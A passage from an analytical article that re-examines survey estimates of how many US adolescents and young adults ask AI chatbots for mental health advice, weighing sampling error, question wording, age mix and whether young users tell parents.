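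A fairer comparison would cover the same ages. More 12- to 17-year-olds had therapy within a single year (about 20%) than had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice by late 2025 (about 16%, or 14% with the age correction). Matching the time periods could only widen the gap, because the share who had ever had therapy must be at least as high as the share who had it in one year.

Counting other forms of treatment also widens the gap. *Nearly 1 in 3 US adolescents are getting mental health treatment* (Foster, 2024) reports SAMHSA's estimate that more than 8 million 12- to 17-year-olds received counseling, medication or another mental health treatment in 2023. That is about twice the number of minors who had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice, based on the RAND survey's figures.

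## How much use has grown since the earlier survey

RAND announced the 19.2% as a rise of more than 40% over the past year. McBain and colleagues had found 13.1% in the earlier RAND survey, and 19.2 is 47% more than that. But the two surveys differed in their panels, wording and mix of ages.

| | Earlier RAND survey | RAND survey |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | February to March 2025 | November 2025 |
| Panels | RAND's American Life Panel and Ipsos' KnowledgePanel | RAND's American Youth Panel |
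| Answered / invited | 1,058 of 2,125 (49.8%) | 1,009 of 1,727 (58.4%) |
| Technology asked about | "Generative AI", with a definition | "AI chatbot" |
| Products named | ChatGPT, Gemini, My AI | The same three, plus Character.AI and Meta AI |
| Feelings named | Sad, angry, nervous | Sad, angry, nervous, stressed |
| Weighted share aged 12–14 / 15–17 / 18–21 | 30.0% / 33.0% / 37.0% | 20.0% / 39.6% / 40.4% |
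| Had ever asked for mental health advice | 13.1% (5.4 million) | 19.2% (8.2 million) |
| The same, ages 18–21 | 22.2% | 24.1% |
| Users who asked at least monthly | 65.5% | 42.8% |
| Users who found the advice helpful | 92.7% | 91.7% |

The earlier survey was conducted in February and March 2025, according to the team's own earlier paper and *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025), a news release from Brown University School of Public Health, a co-author's institution. That was eight or nine months before the newer survey. In the JAMA Pediatrics paper, however, McBain and colleagues call it a 2024 survey, and RAND's press release places it "a year earlier". AJMC and Psychiatric News Alert's *One in Five Adolescents Uses Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* (2026) repeated the wrong year. If anything, the mistake makes the growth look slower than it was, because the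 same rise took less time.

News reports also differ on the size of the rise. Powell puts it at 60%, based on a rise from one in eight to one in five, both rounded figures. AJMC calls it "a 6.1% increase", but the rise was 6.1 percentage points.

### What the new wording could have done

Each change in wording could have raised the November figure even if behavior had not changed. The word "stressed" applies to more students, assuming respondents saw it. Some people may have answered yes only because the question named Character.AI, whose characters they would not think of as generative AI.

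McBain and colleagues acknowledge that the wording was "slightly different" but do not estimate the effect. They could not have done so from these two surveys, because the wording, the panel and the date all changed at once. Measuring the effect would require giving the old question to a random half of a new sample and the new question to the other half.

The effect of the change of panel is harder to judge. Ipsos, a market research company, also recruits its KnowledgePanel by randomly sampling households. But two panels recruited at different times by different organizations may differ in how much their members like new technology, and neither set of weights is known to correct for that.

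### Whether chance could explain the rise

Psychiatric News Alert describes the increase as significant, but McBain and colleagues report no test of it. A simple one is possible from the published figures. If both surveys were simple random samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.131 × 0.869 / 1,058 + 0.192 × 0.808 / 1,009) ≈ 0.016.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the 6.1-point rise is about 2.9 to 9.3 points. If weighting doubles the variance, the interval widens to 1.6 to 10.6 points, or relative growth of roughly 10% to 95%. "More than 40%" fairly describes the middle of that very wide range.

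Doubling the variance is a reasonable adjustment for the earlier survey. Only 147 of its 1,058 respondents were aged 18 to 21, but they represented 37% of the population surveyed, so each of their answers counted about 3.6 times as much as a younger respondent's. By a rough calculation, this unequal weighting alone raises the variance of the 13.1% estimate by about 80%.

Neither interval adjusts for the difference in age mix between the surveys. Part of the rise comes from the low weight that the November survey gave to 12- to 14-year-olds. The next table corrects for this, using rates calculated from the unweighted counts that McBain and colleagues published for each survey. The last row combines the rates as if both samples were 30% aged 12–14, 30% aged 15–17 and 40% aged 18–21.

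| Age group | Earlier RAND survey | RAND survey | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–14 | 27 of 433 (6.2%) | 23 of 229 (10.0%) | +3.8 |
| 15–17 | 53 of 475 (11.2%) | 83 of 448 (18.5%) | +7.4 |
| 18–21 | 32 of 147 (21.8%) | 78 of 315 (24.8%) | +3.0 |
| All, same age mix | 13.9% | 18.5% | +4.6 |

If both surveys had the same age mix, the relative growth would be about 33% instead of 47%. The 95% interval for the 4.6-point rise runs from about 0.7 to 8.4 points. This interval accounts only for the uneven numbers in each age group. Weighting for race, sex and region would widen it further, possibly enough to include zero. More young people had probably asked a chatbot for advice by November, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the published percentages.

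The new wording could account for the remaining rise if about one in four users said yes in November only because of the added word or the added products. That share seems high. One in eight would be less surprising and would cut the rise to a little over two points.

### Growth among minors

Use grew most clearly among those under 18. Neither paper gives a rate for all minors, but one can be calculated from the published totals. In the earlier survey, 22.2% of the 15.2 million people aged 18 to 21 were users, or 3.4 million. Subtracting them from the total of 5.4 million users leaves 2.0 million among 25.9 million minors, or 7.8%. The November rate was 15.8%, so use among minors appears to have doubled.

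With the two younger age groups weighted equally, use rose from 8.7% to 14.3%, a somewhat smaller increase of 5.6 points. This rise is much harder to attribute to chance than the rise for the whole sample, because the earlier survey had 908 minors with usable answers. Even if weighting doubles the variance, the interval stays above zero, at roughly 1 to 10 points. The change in wording could still explain some of the rise.

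RAND's data on schoolwork make it more believable that minors' use of chatbots for mental health advice really grew. According to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026), the share of students in the American Youth Panel who used AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025. The education news site K-12 Dive reports that the share rose from 30% to 46% in middle school and from 49% to 63% in high school. A teenager who regularly uses ChatGPT for homework also has it at hand when a friendship ends. But these figures show only that more teenagers had the opportunity to ask a chatbot for mental health advice, not that more of them did.

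Among 18- to 21-year-olds, the published rate rose slightly, from 22.2% to 24.1%. The first figure was based on only 147 people, and McBain and colleagues urged caution about it. The true change could range from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 10, and allowing for weighting would widen that range. This is too uncertain to conclude that use among young adults had leveled off or grew more slowly than among minors.

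The number of users aged 18 to 21 rose by about 800,000. But more than half of that increase is because the November sample represents 17.3 million people of that age, while the earlier one represents 15.2 million. The real population can't have grown that much in nine months.

### Regular use did not grow

The share of young people who regularly asked chatbots for mental health advice was about the same in both surveys. In the earlier survey, 65.5% of users asked at least monthly, and 65.5% of 13.1% is 8.6% of all young people. In November it was 42.8% of 19.2%, or 8.2%. The following figures are calculations from the published percentages and population totals:

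| Share of all aged 12–21 | Earlier RAND survey | RAND survey |
|---|---|---|
| Asked at least monthly | 8.6% (3.5 million) | 8.2% (3.5 million) |
| Asked less often | 4.5% (1.9 million) | 11.0% (4.7 million) |
| Had ever asked | 13.1% (5.4 million) | 19.2% (8.2 million) |

The whole increase is in the middle row. These estimates also have margins of error, and if weighting doubles the variance, monthly use could have fallen by nearly 4 percentage points or risen by about 3. The two surveys could therefore have missed a moderate increase in regular use. But RAND's figures provide no evidence of one, and the "more than 40%" describes growth in the number of people who had tried a chatbot for this purpose, not in the number who relied on one.

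The share of users who sought advice monthly fell from 65.5% to 42.8%. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large, even though the two surveys had only 112 and 184 users. The earlier survey also offered "never" as an answer, but only three users chose it. The later survey's broader question is a better explanation. It added "stressed" and named more products, which would bring in people with a weaker connection to the subject, most of whom would answer "hardly ever". Real growth could produce the same pattern, because people who have only recently tried something have had little time to form a habit.

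In the JAMA Pediatrics paper, McBain and colleagues compare the 13.1% with the 19.2% but leave out the earlier monthly figure, which had been prominent until then. In the RAND podcast *Youth Are Using Chatbots as Therapists. What Are the Risks?* (2026), recorded before the new results came out, McBain said that about two-thirds of users were seeking advice "pretty often". He also argued that people would probably stop if the responses were lousy. By that reasoning, the November survey reflects less well on the chatbots, unless most users had no further need of advice.

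An "ever used" measure tends to rise even when behavior stays the same. People who asked only once still count as users in every later survey, while each month others ask for the first time. Suppose that every month a fixed fraction h of those who have never asked do so. If the share of users starts at p₀, then after t months it is

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − h)ᵗ.

This share rises every month even if the rate of first attempts stays constant and nobody asks twice. The monthly rate, h, must be about 0.64% for the share to rise from 13.9% to 18.5% in eight and a half months, using the figures with the same age mix. It must average about 0.56% for the share to rise from zero at ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to 13.9% by the start of March 2025. The two rates are close, so young people may have been trying chatbots for advice at a similar pace all along.

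With the published 13.1% and 19.2%, h instead rises from about 0.5% to 0.9%. Whether growth sped up in 2025 therefore depends heavily on the age correction, even before accounting for differences in the surveys' wording. The formula also ignores children who turn 12 and adults who turn 22, and it assumes everyone is equally likely to try chatbots for mental health advice.

Hao Yu told Powell in an interview that the change was "a rapid increase in one year", which fits the number of people who have ever tried chatbots for mental health advice. A survey would need to ask about use in the past month, in the same words each time, to find out whether young people are coming to depend on them. Jonathan Cantor, a co-author of both papers, told Dolan (2025), in *One in eight US adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots*, that researchers should keep asking similar questions to track trends.

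### Which findings appeared twice

The age difference was similar in both surveys. People aged 18 to 21 had about four times the odds of being users in the earlier survey (adjusted odds ratio 3.99, 95% confidence interval 1.90 to 8.34) and 3.65 times the odds in November. Just over nine in ten users called the advice at least somewhat helpful in both surveys. The team did not ask about disclosure until November, so there is no earlier figure for secrecy to compare.

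In November, females had about twice the odds of being users, but the earlier survey found no statistically significant difference between the sexes. With 112 users, the earlier survey had a fair chance of detecting a gap that wide, but it could have missed one. The gap may have opened during 2025, or the word "stressed" may have led more girls than boys to answer yes. A third survey would help show whether the gap lasts.

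The findings about Black respondents changed the most. In the earlier survey, Black users had much lower odds than White users of calling the advice helpful (adjusted odds ratio 0.15, confidence interval 0.04 to 0.65). McBain and colleagues suggested that chatbots might lack cultural competency, meaning they respond poorly to people from some backgrounds. Cantor told Dolan that the study could not determine the reason.

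That result is based on very few answers. Only 8 of the 112 users of all races called the advice unhelpful. The paper does not give the number of Black users, but if the 103 Black respondents used chatbots for advice at the overall rate, about 13 of them were users.

All 16 Black users in the November survey gave the same answer about whether the advice was helpful. That answer must have been favorable, because they make up roughly 12% of users after weighting, and only 8.3% of users called the advice unhelpful. The survey found that Black users were more likely to ask for advice at least monthly, but this finding rests on the same 16 people, and the earlier paper does not report such a difference.

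The two results seem to conflict, since one suggests that chatbots serve Black youth badly and the other that Black youth rely on them more than others do. But both surveys included so few people that chance could have produced both results.

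## Why other surveys give lower and higher figures

In other American surveys, the share of young people who turn to AI with their feelings ranges from 12% to nearly 60%. The lowest figure comes from Pew Research Center, which surveyed teenagers a few weeks before RAND did. The Jed Foundation (2026) previewed the highest in July, from a survey of students in schools that take part in a nonprofit's mental health programs. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), from Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, gives a figure between the two.

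| Survey | Who answered | Dates | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier RAND survey | 1,058 people aged 12–21, national | Feb.–March 2025 | Ever used generative AI for advice or help when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% (about 8% of minors) |
| Pew Research Center | 1,458 teenagers aged 13–17, national | Sept. 25–Oct. 9, 2025 | Ever used AI chatbots to "get emotional support or advice" | 12% |
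| RAND survey | 1,009 people aged 12–21, national | Nov. 2025 | Ever asked an AI chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% (about 16% of minors) |
| The Jed Foundation | More than 5,500 middle and high school students in 21 schools and districts | Oct. 2025–April 2026 | Used AI when sad, stressed or lonely (the foundation's summary) | Nearly 3 in 5 |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 children aged 9–17, national | March 18–26, 2026 | How often they use AI for "discussing your feelings or personal problems" | 37% of those who use AI |

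In Pew's survey, 64% of teenagers used chatbots, so at most 64% could have asked one for mental health advice. Of all teenagers, 57% had used one to search for information, 54% to get help with schoolwork and 47% for fun. Emotional support or advice was the least common of the eight uses Pew listed, below casual conversation (16%).

The ceiling had probably risen by 2026. Common Sense Media reports that by March, 71% of children aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 or 17 had used a chatbot. In the organization's separate survey on screen media, described in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time.

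### What the questions covered

The Jed Foundation's "nearly 3 in 5" is close to that ceiling. If that figure covered chatbots alone and 64% of the students used them, more than nine in ten of those users would have turned to a chatbot when they felt bad. In Pew's survey, only 18% of chatbot users had ever gone to one for emotional support or advice.

The foundation was probably measuring something broader. It reports on AI of every type, and its summary describes how students felt when they used AI but not what they used it for. A student who made silly pictures with an image generator to cheer up after a bad day might well count, as might one who was stressed about an essay and had ChatGPT outline it. Other results from the same students fit this reading. More than one in ten talked to AI for companionship, and nearly a third had used it for relationship or problem-solving advice, which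 is about half the share who had used it when sad, stressed or lonely.

That figure also differs between accounts. The Jed Foundation's *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026), which announced the final results in October, gives "more than half" and adds "overwhelmed" to the list of feelings. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) gives nearly two-thirds, apparently for a wider group that includes students who use AI as a companion.

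Common Sense Media's question is broad in a different way, because it requires neither a bad mood nor a request for advice. A girl who tells ChatGPT she is thrilled to have made the team has discussed her feelings. The survey's definition of AI also includes the summaries that appear above search results, which more children had used (75%) than had used chatbots (67%). A child who types "why is my friend ignoring me" into Google and reads the summary could reasonably answer yes.

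The question format may also affect the figures. Common Sense Media asked how often children used AI for each purpose, with "never" as one of the answers, while Pew asked for a yes or no. Asking "how often" makes a behavior seem normal and gives a child who has done it once or twice an easy way to admit it.

An earlier Common Sense Media survey had a more extreme problem with definitions. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported that most 13- to 17-year-olds had used a companion by July 2025. Companions are a type of chatbot, yet Pew found two months later that only 64% used chatbots of any kind. Slides by Robb, one of the organization's researchers, show that the survey told teenagers they could use an AI companion to chat about their day or anything on their mind, talk through feelings, or role-play with fictional characters. The explanation excluded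 homework helpers, but ChatGPT can do everything on that list, so a teenager who had used it only to plan a birthday party could have counted it as a companion.

### Shares of what, and how often

Common Sense Media's 37% is a share of the children who use AI. Since 86% of all the children surveyed use it, the share of all 9- to 17-year-olds is about 32%. Pew's 12% of all teenagers and 18% of teenage chatbot users are also the same people. Comparing Common Sense Media's 37% with Pew's 12% would therefore compare a share of users with a share of all teenagers.

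The time window has an even larger effect. The RAND and Pew questions covered a respondent's whole life. Common Sense Media's data on frequency support several accurate figures, which shrink quickly as the window narrows. Of all the children, about 32% discussed feelings or problems with AI at least occasionally, 20% at least monthly, 11% at least weekly and 4% daily.

But the time window doesn't explain why Common Sense Media's figures are higher than RAND's. In the RAND survey, 8.2% of young people asked for mental health advice at least monthly, compared with Common Sense Media's 20%, even though RAND's sample was older and this use is more common among older teenagers. The most likely reason is that Common Sense Media asked a broader question. Use may also have grown in the four months between the surveys, but it would have had to more than double to explain the whole gap.

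### Ages, schools and parents

In Common Sense Media's data, the share who discuss feelings or problems with AI rises from about 23% at ages 9 to 12 to 35% at ages 13 to 15 and 44% at 16 and 17. These are shares of all children, converted from the published shares of AI users. For ages 13 to 17 together, the figure is about 38%, roughly three times Pew's. Leaving out the younger children widens the gap with Pew's figure.

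The Jed Foundation, by contrast, found that middle school students were more likely than high school students to use AI when sad, stressed or lonely, although high school students used AI more overall. Younger students may really be more inclined to open an AI app when upset, even if only for entertainment. But the foundation did not randomly sample the country's schools, so a few middle schools with unusual students could also have produced the difference.

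All the schools and districts had enrolled in the foundation's programs. Some may have joined because many of their students were struggling, which would raise the figure. In others, the programs may have made students more willing to talk to an adult, which would lower it. Surveying more students in the same schools would not correct either bias.

The number of students also makes the result look more precise than it is. For a simple random sample of 5,500, the margin of error around 60% would be 1.3 percentage points. Students at one school share teachers, rules about AI and friends, so their answers tend to resemble each other. When a survey reaches people in clusters, the design effect is roughly

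1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of people in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between the answers of two people in the same cluster. Here m is about 260. If ρ were only 0.02, which is a hypothetical value, the design effect would be 6.2 and the margin would grow to 3.2 points.

Parents may have affected the national surveys more. Pew recruited teenagers through parents who belonged to Ipsos' KnowledgePanel, one of the two panels in the earlier RAND survey. Parents first answered questions that included whether they would be okay with their teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot. Their teenager then answered questions on the same subject. Some teenagers may have worried that a parent would see their answers. Also, 449 parents, or 22% of those eligible, did not let Pew contact their child.

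RAND invites its panel members directly, which gives teenagers somewhat more privacy and could account for part of the difference between RAND and Pew. But this can't be the main reason surveys disagree, because Common Sense Media, like Pew, recruited children through their parents, who received the link by email and passed it on, and its figure is much higher than RAND's.

Nonresponse is a problem for all of the national surveys. Pew's response rate was 1.2% and Common Sense Media's was 4.0%, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or dropped out of it as a nonrespondent. Both organizations adjusted their results for more traits than RAND did. Pew's weights for teenagers include household income, and Common Sense Media's include how often the parent uses the internet.

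### Pew's 12% and RAND's 16%

The Pew and RAND questions are similar enough to compare in detail. The RAND survey implies a figure of 15.8% for 12- to 17-year-olds, 3.8 percentage points above Pew's result.

Pew publishes a margin of error of 3.3 points, but that applies to percentages near 50%. The margin is smaller for a result near 12%:

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,458) × √1.65 ≈ 0.021.

The last factor adjusts for weighting, using the design effect implied by Pew's published margin of error. This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 14% for Pew's figure. For the 677 minors in RAND's detailed analysis, the same calculation gives a margin of 3.5 points and an interval of roughly 12% to 19%.

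The margin of error for the difference between two independent surveys is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, here √(2.1² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.1 points. The difference is 3.8 points, slightly less than that margin, so chance alone could explain it.

The age ranges differ slightly, because Pew's sample starts at 13 and RAND's at 12. The RAND survey also gave too little weight to children under 15. Both problems can be roughly corrected by taking two years of age from RAND's 12–14 group and three from its 15–17 group:

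0.4 × 10.0% + 0.6 × 18.5% ≈ 15.1%.

This probably understates the rate a little, since 13- and 14-year-olds likely ask chatbots for advice more than 12-year-olds do. The difference from Pew's figure is now about 3 points, with a margin of error of 4 points.

Pew surveyed teenagers roughly six weeks before RAND did, which could account for another percentage point of the difference. The earlier RAND survey gives 9.2% for ages 13 to 17 by the same method. If use then rose steadily to 15.1% in November, it grew by about 0.7 points a month. About 2 points of the difference remain, or less if RAND's change of wording inflated the growth.

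The wording could easily produce a difference of that size. A student who asks ChatGPT how to calm down before a chemistry exam counts as a user in the RAND survey. But she might not call that "emotional support", and "get help with schoolwork", which was also on Pew's list, fits better. Pew first asked whether teenagers "ever use" a chatbot, in the present tense, and asked about emotional support only if they said yes. Someone who confided in a chatbot during one bad month and then stopped might have said no. Pew's examples of chatbots were ChatGPT, Copilot and Character.AI, which gave a 13-year-old who talks only to Snapchat's My AI less help in recognizing it as a chatbot than the RAND survey did.

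Some of these differences could raise Pew's figure instead. "Emotional support or advice" can be read as including advice of any kind, so a teenager who had asked a chatbot which elective to take might have said yes. But most of the likely effects would lower Pew's figure relative to RAND's, and Pew's is the lower of the two.

### A defensible range

Pew's 12% and the RAND survey's 14% to 16% can be treated as estimates of roughly the same thing. By late 2025, then, about one in eight to one in six Americans aged 12 to 17, or 3 million to 4 million people, had asked a chatbot at least once for advice or support with their feelings. Allowing for sampling error, the share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 18%.

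Weighting each survey by its precision gives an average of about 13% for ages 13 to 17, with a margin of 2 points. But this calculation assumes that the surveys differ only by chance, when they also differ in question wording and in whether parents were present.

The estimate for young adults is weaker because Pew, Common Sense Media and the Jed Foundation's school survey did not cover them. RAND's 24.1% for ages 18 to 21 comes from 315 people and has a margin of about 6 points with the same design effect, so a range of 18% to 30% is reasonable. The earlier RAND survey's 22.2% falls within that range, but the same team produced both figures with similar questions, so a flaw in the approach would affect both. One other survey that includes this age group, The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care*, found that 12% of people aged 13 to 24 said they used generative AI "for their mental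 health", a label that many people who were merely stressed would not apply to themselves.

Common Sense Media's 32% measures how many children talk to AI about their lives, so it does not belong in either range. It is the better source for that broader measure, and it will also help measure growth because the organization plans to repeat the survey with new groups of children. The Jed Foundation's 3 in 5 is more useful for comparing students within the survey and should not be used as a national estimate of chatbot use for mental health advice.

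All these figures date from April 2026 or earlier. If use has kept growing since, the ranges are now too low.

### Girls, boys and Black teenagers

Pew's survey also gives reason to doubt two of RAND's comparisons between groups. In the RAND survey, females had about twice the odds of having asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Pew found little difference between teenage boys and girls in whether they use chatbots or what they use them for. The gap between the sexes may be widest among 18- to 21-year-olds, whom Pew did not survey. But the earlier RAND survey found no clear gap either, so the difference is less certain than its low P value suggests.

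The surveys also disagree about race. RAND found almost no difference between Black and White respondents in whether they had ever asked for advice. In Pew's survey, 21% of Black teenagers had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, compared with 13% of Hispanic and 8% of White teenagers. Pew's result deserves more weight because Pew interviewed 279 Black teenagers, while RAND's analysis includes only 94 Black respondents of all ages. Pew deliberately invited more Black families and offered them $40 instead of $10. The 13-point difference between Black and White teenagers has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

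Part of the difference reflects higher chatbot use in general among Black teenagers, who were also more likely than White teenagers to use chatbots for schoolwork, news and casual conversation. Common Sense Media reports a similar pattern among children who use AI. Black and Latino children were more likely than White children to ask it about their health or their future and to practice conversations with it, but Common Sense Media does not list discussing feelings among these differences.

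### Emotional use and poorer mental health

The Jed Foundation's most widely reported result is that students who used AI for emotional support, problem-solving advice or companionship, or when they felt bad, were lonelier than other students and more likely to have poor mental health. They also had a greater history of suicidal thoughts and behaviors. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the data do not show whether AI use contributes to poor mental health or whether students already in distress are more likely to turn to AI.

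Some of the association comes from the question itself. Students who are often sad have more occasions on which they could use AI while sad. Suppose that every time any student has a bad day, there is a 5% chance that they will turn to a chatbot, and that the chatbot has no effect on them at all. After n bad days, the chance that a student has done so at least once is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

Suppose every student has a 5% chance of asking a chatbot for advice on any bad day. A student with two bad days in a year then has about a 10% chance of asking at least once, and a student with twenty has a 64% chance. A survey of these imaginary students would show a strong link between AI use and low mood, even though the chatbot had neither helped nor harmed anyone.

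Another weakness of the result on suicidal behavior is that a history of suicidal thoughts can go back years, so for some students it must have begun before they first used a chatbot. Chatbots can't have caused those earlier thoughts, though they could have made later ones better or worse.

In a related finding from Common Sense Media, 45% of children who used AI and often or sometimes felt lonely had discussed feelings or problems with it, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. Children who found it hard to make friends were also more likely to have had these conversations. The organization, too, cautions that a single survey can't show whether AI use makes children lonelier or lonely children use AI more.

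Whatever the direction of cause, these results mean that many of the young people who most need help are talking to chatbots. Among children who had discussed feelings or problems with AI, 39% said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support. Many of the others may not have needed a referral, such as a child who wanted to complain about a brother. But even among those who often or sometimes felt lonely, only 48% said a chatbot had told them where to find support.

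## Whom young people tell, and why most tell no one

In the RAND survey, 63.3% of users had told no one that they had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. McBain and colleagues report that 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. A friend or parent who knows about the conversation could suggest other help if the chatbot doesn't.

The last two figures are almost certainly shares of all users, not just of those who told someone. Everyone in that smaller group told at least one person, so the percentages within it would have to add up to 100% or more. Friends and trusted adults were the most common choices, yet they add up to only 44.4%. Users therefore divide as follows:

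| Whom users told | Share of users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| No one | 63.3% | 5.2 million |
| Someone, but no trusted adult | 20.3% | 1.7 million |
| A trusted adult | 16.4% | 1.3 million |

The middle row is what remains after subtracting the other rows from the total. Since 28.0% told a friend and 20.3% told someone but no trusted adult, at least 7.7% told both a friend and a trusted adult.

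RAND announced that most users had not told "anyone". The 16.4% figure also lets us safely deduce that most had not told their parents. At least 83.6% of users told no parent, and the real share is probably higher because some of the other 16.4% told only a teacher or a physician. The 16.4% represents about 30 of the 184 users, so its margin of error is about 8 percentage points if weighting doubles the variance. Even at the top of that range, three-quarters of users had told no parent.

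About half of all users were legal adults, though, and McBain and colleagues give no separate disclosure figure for minors. It is normal for a 20-year-old at college not to tell her father that she asked ChatGPT about a breakup, but more people would worry if a 13-year-old kept the same thing from her parents.

The researchers found no statistically significant differences in disclosure by sex, age, race, region or recent contact with a physician. With so few users, they could easily have missed real differences. Hispanic users, for example, had lower odds than White users of having told someone (adjusted odds ratio 0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.18 to 1.18). If, hypothetically, 45% of White users had told someone, that ratio would mean about 27% of Hispanic users had. A gap of that size would matter, but the data are also consistent with no gap.

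### Silence and secrecy

Many of the 63.3% who told no one may have stayed silent because the subject never came up, not because they were hiding it. More than half of users hardly ever asked for advice. A student who once asked a chatbot how to calm down before an exam may have had no more reason to mention it than to report a web search.

The disclosure question also covered only chatbot use, so the answers don't show whether young people had told anyone how they felt. A boy who told his mother all about being bullied, but not that he had asked Gemini what to do, would count as having told no one. So would a boy who told no one about either the bullying or the chatbot.

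The users most likely to need an adult's attention are those who ask chatbots for advice regularly and tell no one. McBain and colleagues don't report how many users do both. But 42.8% of users asked at least monthly and 63.3% told no one, so between 6.1% and 42.8% did both, or 500,000 to 3.5 million people. If regular and occasional users were equally likely to tell no one, the number would be about 2.2 million.

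### Whether the silence is unusual

McBain and colleagues know of no study that measured how often young people tell their parents about mental health care from a human professional. Instead, they cite a federal comparison by Ng and colleagues of teenagers' and parents' answers about medical care. They describe the agreement between those answers as substantial and suggest that parents may know more about their children's conventional care than about their chatbot use.

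The evidence for that is thin. The share of pairs who gave the same answer ranged from 58.7%, on whether the teenager had a personal doctor or nurse, to 88.6%, on whether there was a usual place to go for care. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because when nearly everyone says yes, two people answering independently will usually match. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

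κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For example, 46.5% of parents and 37.6% of teenagers said that the teenager had spent time alone with a doctor. By chance, they would agree in 0.465 × 0.376 + 0.535 × 0.624 ≈ 50.9% of pairs. They actually agreed in 71.5%, which gives a kappa of 0.42. This was the highest of the five kappas Ng and colleagues report, and the lowest was 0.08. A second version of the statistic, which adjusts for very common answers, ranged from 0.17 to 0.77. Only this version reaches the level researchers conventionally call substantial.

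None of the five questions were about mental health care. When a parent and teenager answered differently, the parent had usually reported care that the teenager had not, so most of these differences were not cases of a teenager hiding care from a parent. Parents also rarely need to be told about a checkup, because most of them attend. In the Mott Poll's *Promoting Engagement and Privacy in Teen Healthcare* (2026), a national survey of parents by a University of Michigan children's hospital, 91% of those whose teenager had recently had a checkup said they went along.

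Research on distress itself is a better comparison, and it shows that parents often miss it. *Discordance Between Thoughts of Death and Suicidal Ideation Among Latinx Youth* compares young people's answers with those of their caregivers. In 17.5% of pairs, the young person reported thoughts of death but the caregiver said there were none. Both reported them in only 6.7% of pairs. So when a young person reported such thoughts, the caregiver reported none about 72% of the time. For thoughts of suicide, the figure is about 62%. The percentages suggest a sample of only about 120 pairs, so both figures are rough.

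Parents did somewhat better in *Depression and suicidal behavior in adolescents*, a small study. Of the 34 adolescents, 23 reported suicidal thoughts or behavior, and the parents of about 13 of them recognized it. About ten did not, even though their children were in a clinical study of depression.

Milder differences between parents' and teenagers' accounts are common across the whole population. In a federal survey reported by CDC (2024), 76.9% of parents said their teenager always got the social and emotional support they needed, but only 27.5% of teenagers agreed. *Analysis of Reported Health Care Use by Sexual Orientation Among Youth* found almost no relation (a kappa of 0.06) between parents' reports of delaying a child's care and young people's reports of a serious health problem that went untreated. Part of that mismatch comes from the questions themselves, because a parent can't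 knowingly delay care for a problem nobody has mentioned.

Teenagers have stronger reasons to hide suicidal thoughts than to hide a question about exam nerves, so the disclosure rates in these studies aren't a fair baseline for the 16.4%. But the studies make it doubtful that chatbots have created a new kind of secrecy, because teenagers were already keeping serious distress from their parents before some began telling chatbots about it.

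### What parents know and what they accept

Pew Research Center surveyed teenagers and one parent of each. While 64% of the teenagers said they used chatbots, only 51% of the parents said their teenager did. Even if all of those parents were right, a fifth of the teenagers who used chatbots had a parent who didn't know they did.

Few of these parents wrongly ruled out chatbot use. Only 18% said that their teenager did not use chatbots, half the share of teenagers who didn't. Another 28% were not sure, and 4% had never heard of chatbots. Pew did not ask parents whether their teenager had gone to a chatbot for emotional support, and a parent who knows that their teenager uses ChatGPT for homework may not know that the teenager also talks to it about a breakup.

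Among the parents, 54% said they had talked with their teenager about chatbots and 42% said they had not. CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* reverses these figures, reporting that only 4 in 10 had.

Parents also tend to disapprove of teenagers using chatbots for emotional support. Of the eight uses Pew listed, getting emotional support or advice was the only one that a majority of parents (58%) were not OK with, while 18% were OK with it and 20% were unsure. For searching for information, 79% were OK with their teenager using a chatbot. Teenagers who expect to lose access to the app have a reason not to tell their parents they use it for emotional support, although Pew did not ask teenagers what they expected.

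Acceptance varied with income and race. Among parents in households earning less than $30,000 a year, 30% were OK with emotional use, compared with 18% of those earning $75,000 or more. The figure was 27% for Black parents and 17% for White parents. Poorer families may have fewer alternatives, which would make a free chatbot look better. But although the lowest-income parents were more accepting, fewer of them had talked with their teenager about chatbots (43%, compared with 56% in the highest-income group).

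### Twelve percent of which young people?

The RAND researchers did not ask users why they had told no one. A survey by Surgo Health, a data company, comes closer to an answer because it includes young people's reasons for turning to AI. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* reports that Surgo interviewed 1,340 people aged 13 to 24, online and by phone, in October and November 2025. The Jed Foundation helped design the questions and interpret the answers.

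The survey's best-known figure is that 12% used generative AI for their mental health, but accounts differ on whom the 12% describes. In a Jed Foundation article, the chief executives of the foundation and Surgo give it as a share of all the young people surveyed. Surgo's lead researcher told Hepburn the same in a podcast interview, *How Are Young People Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health?*. MindSite News calls it a share of "all users". But The Jed Foundation's press release, *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026), limits it to young people who reported mental health struggles.

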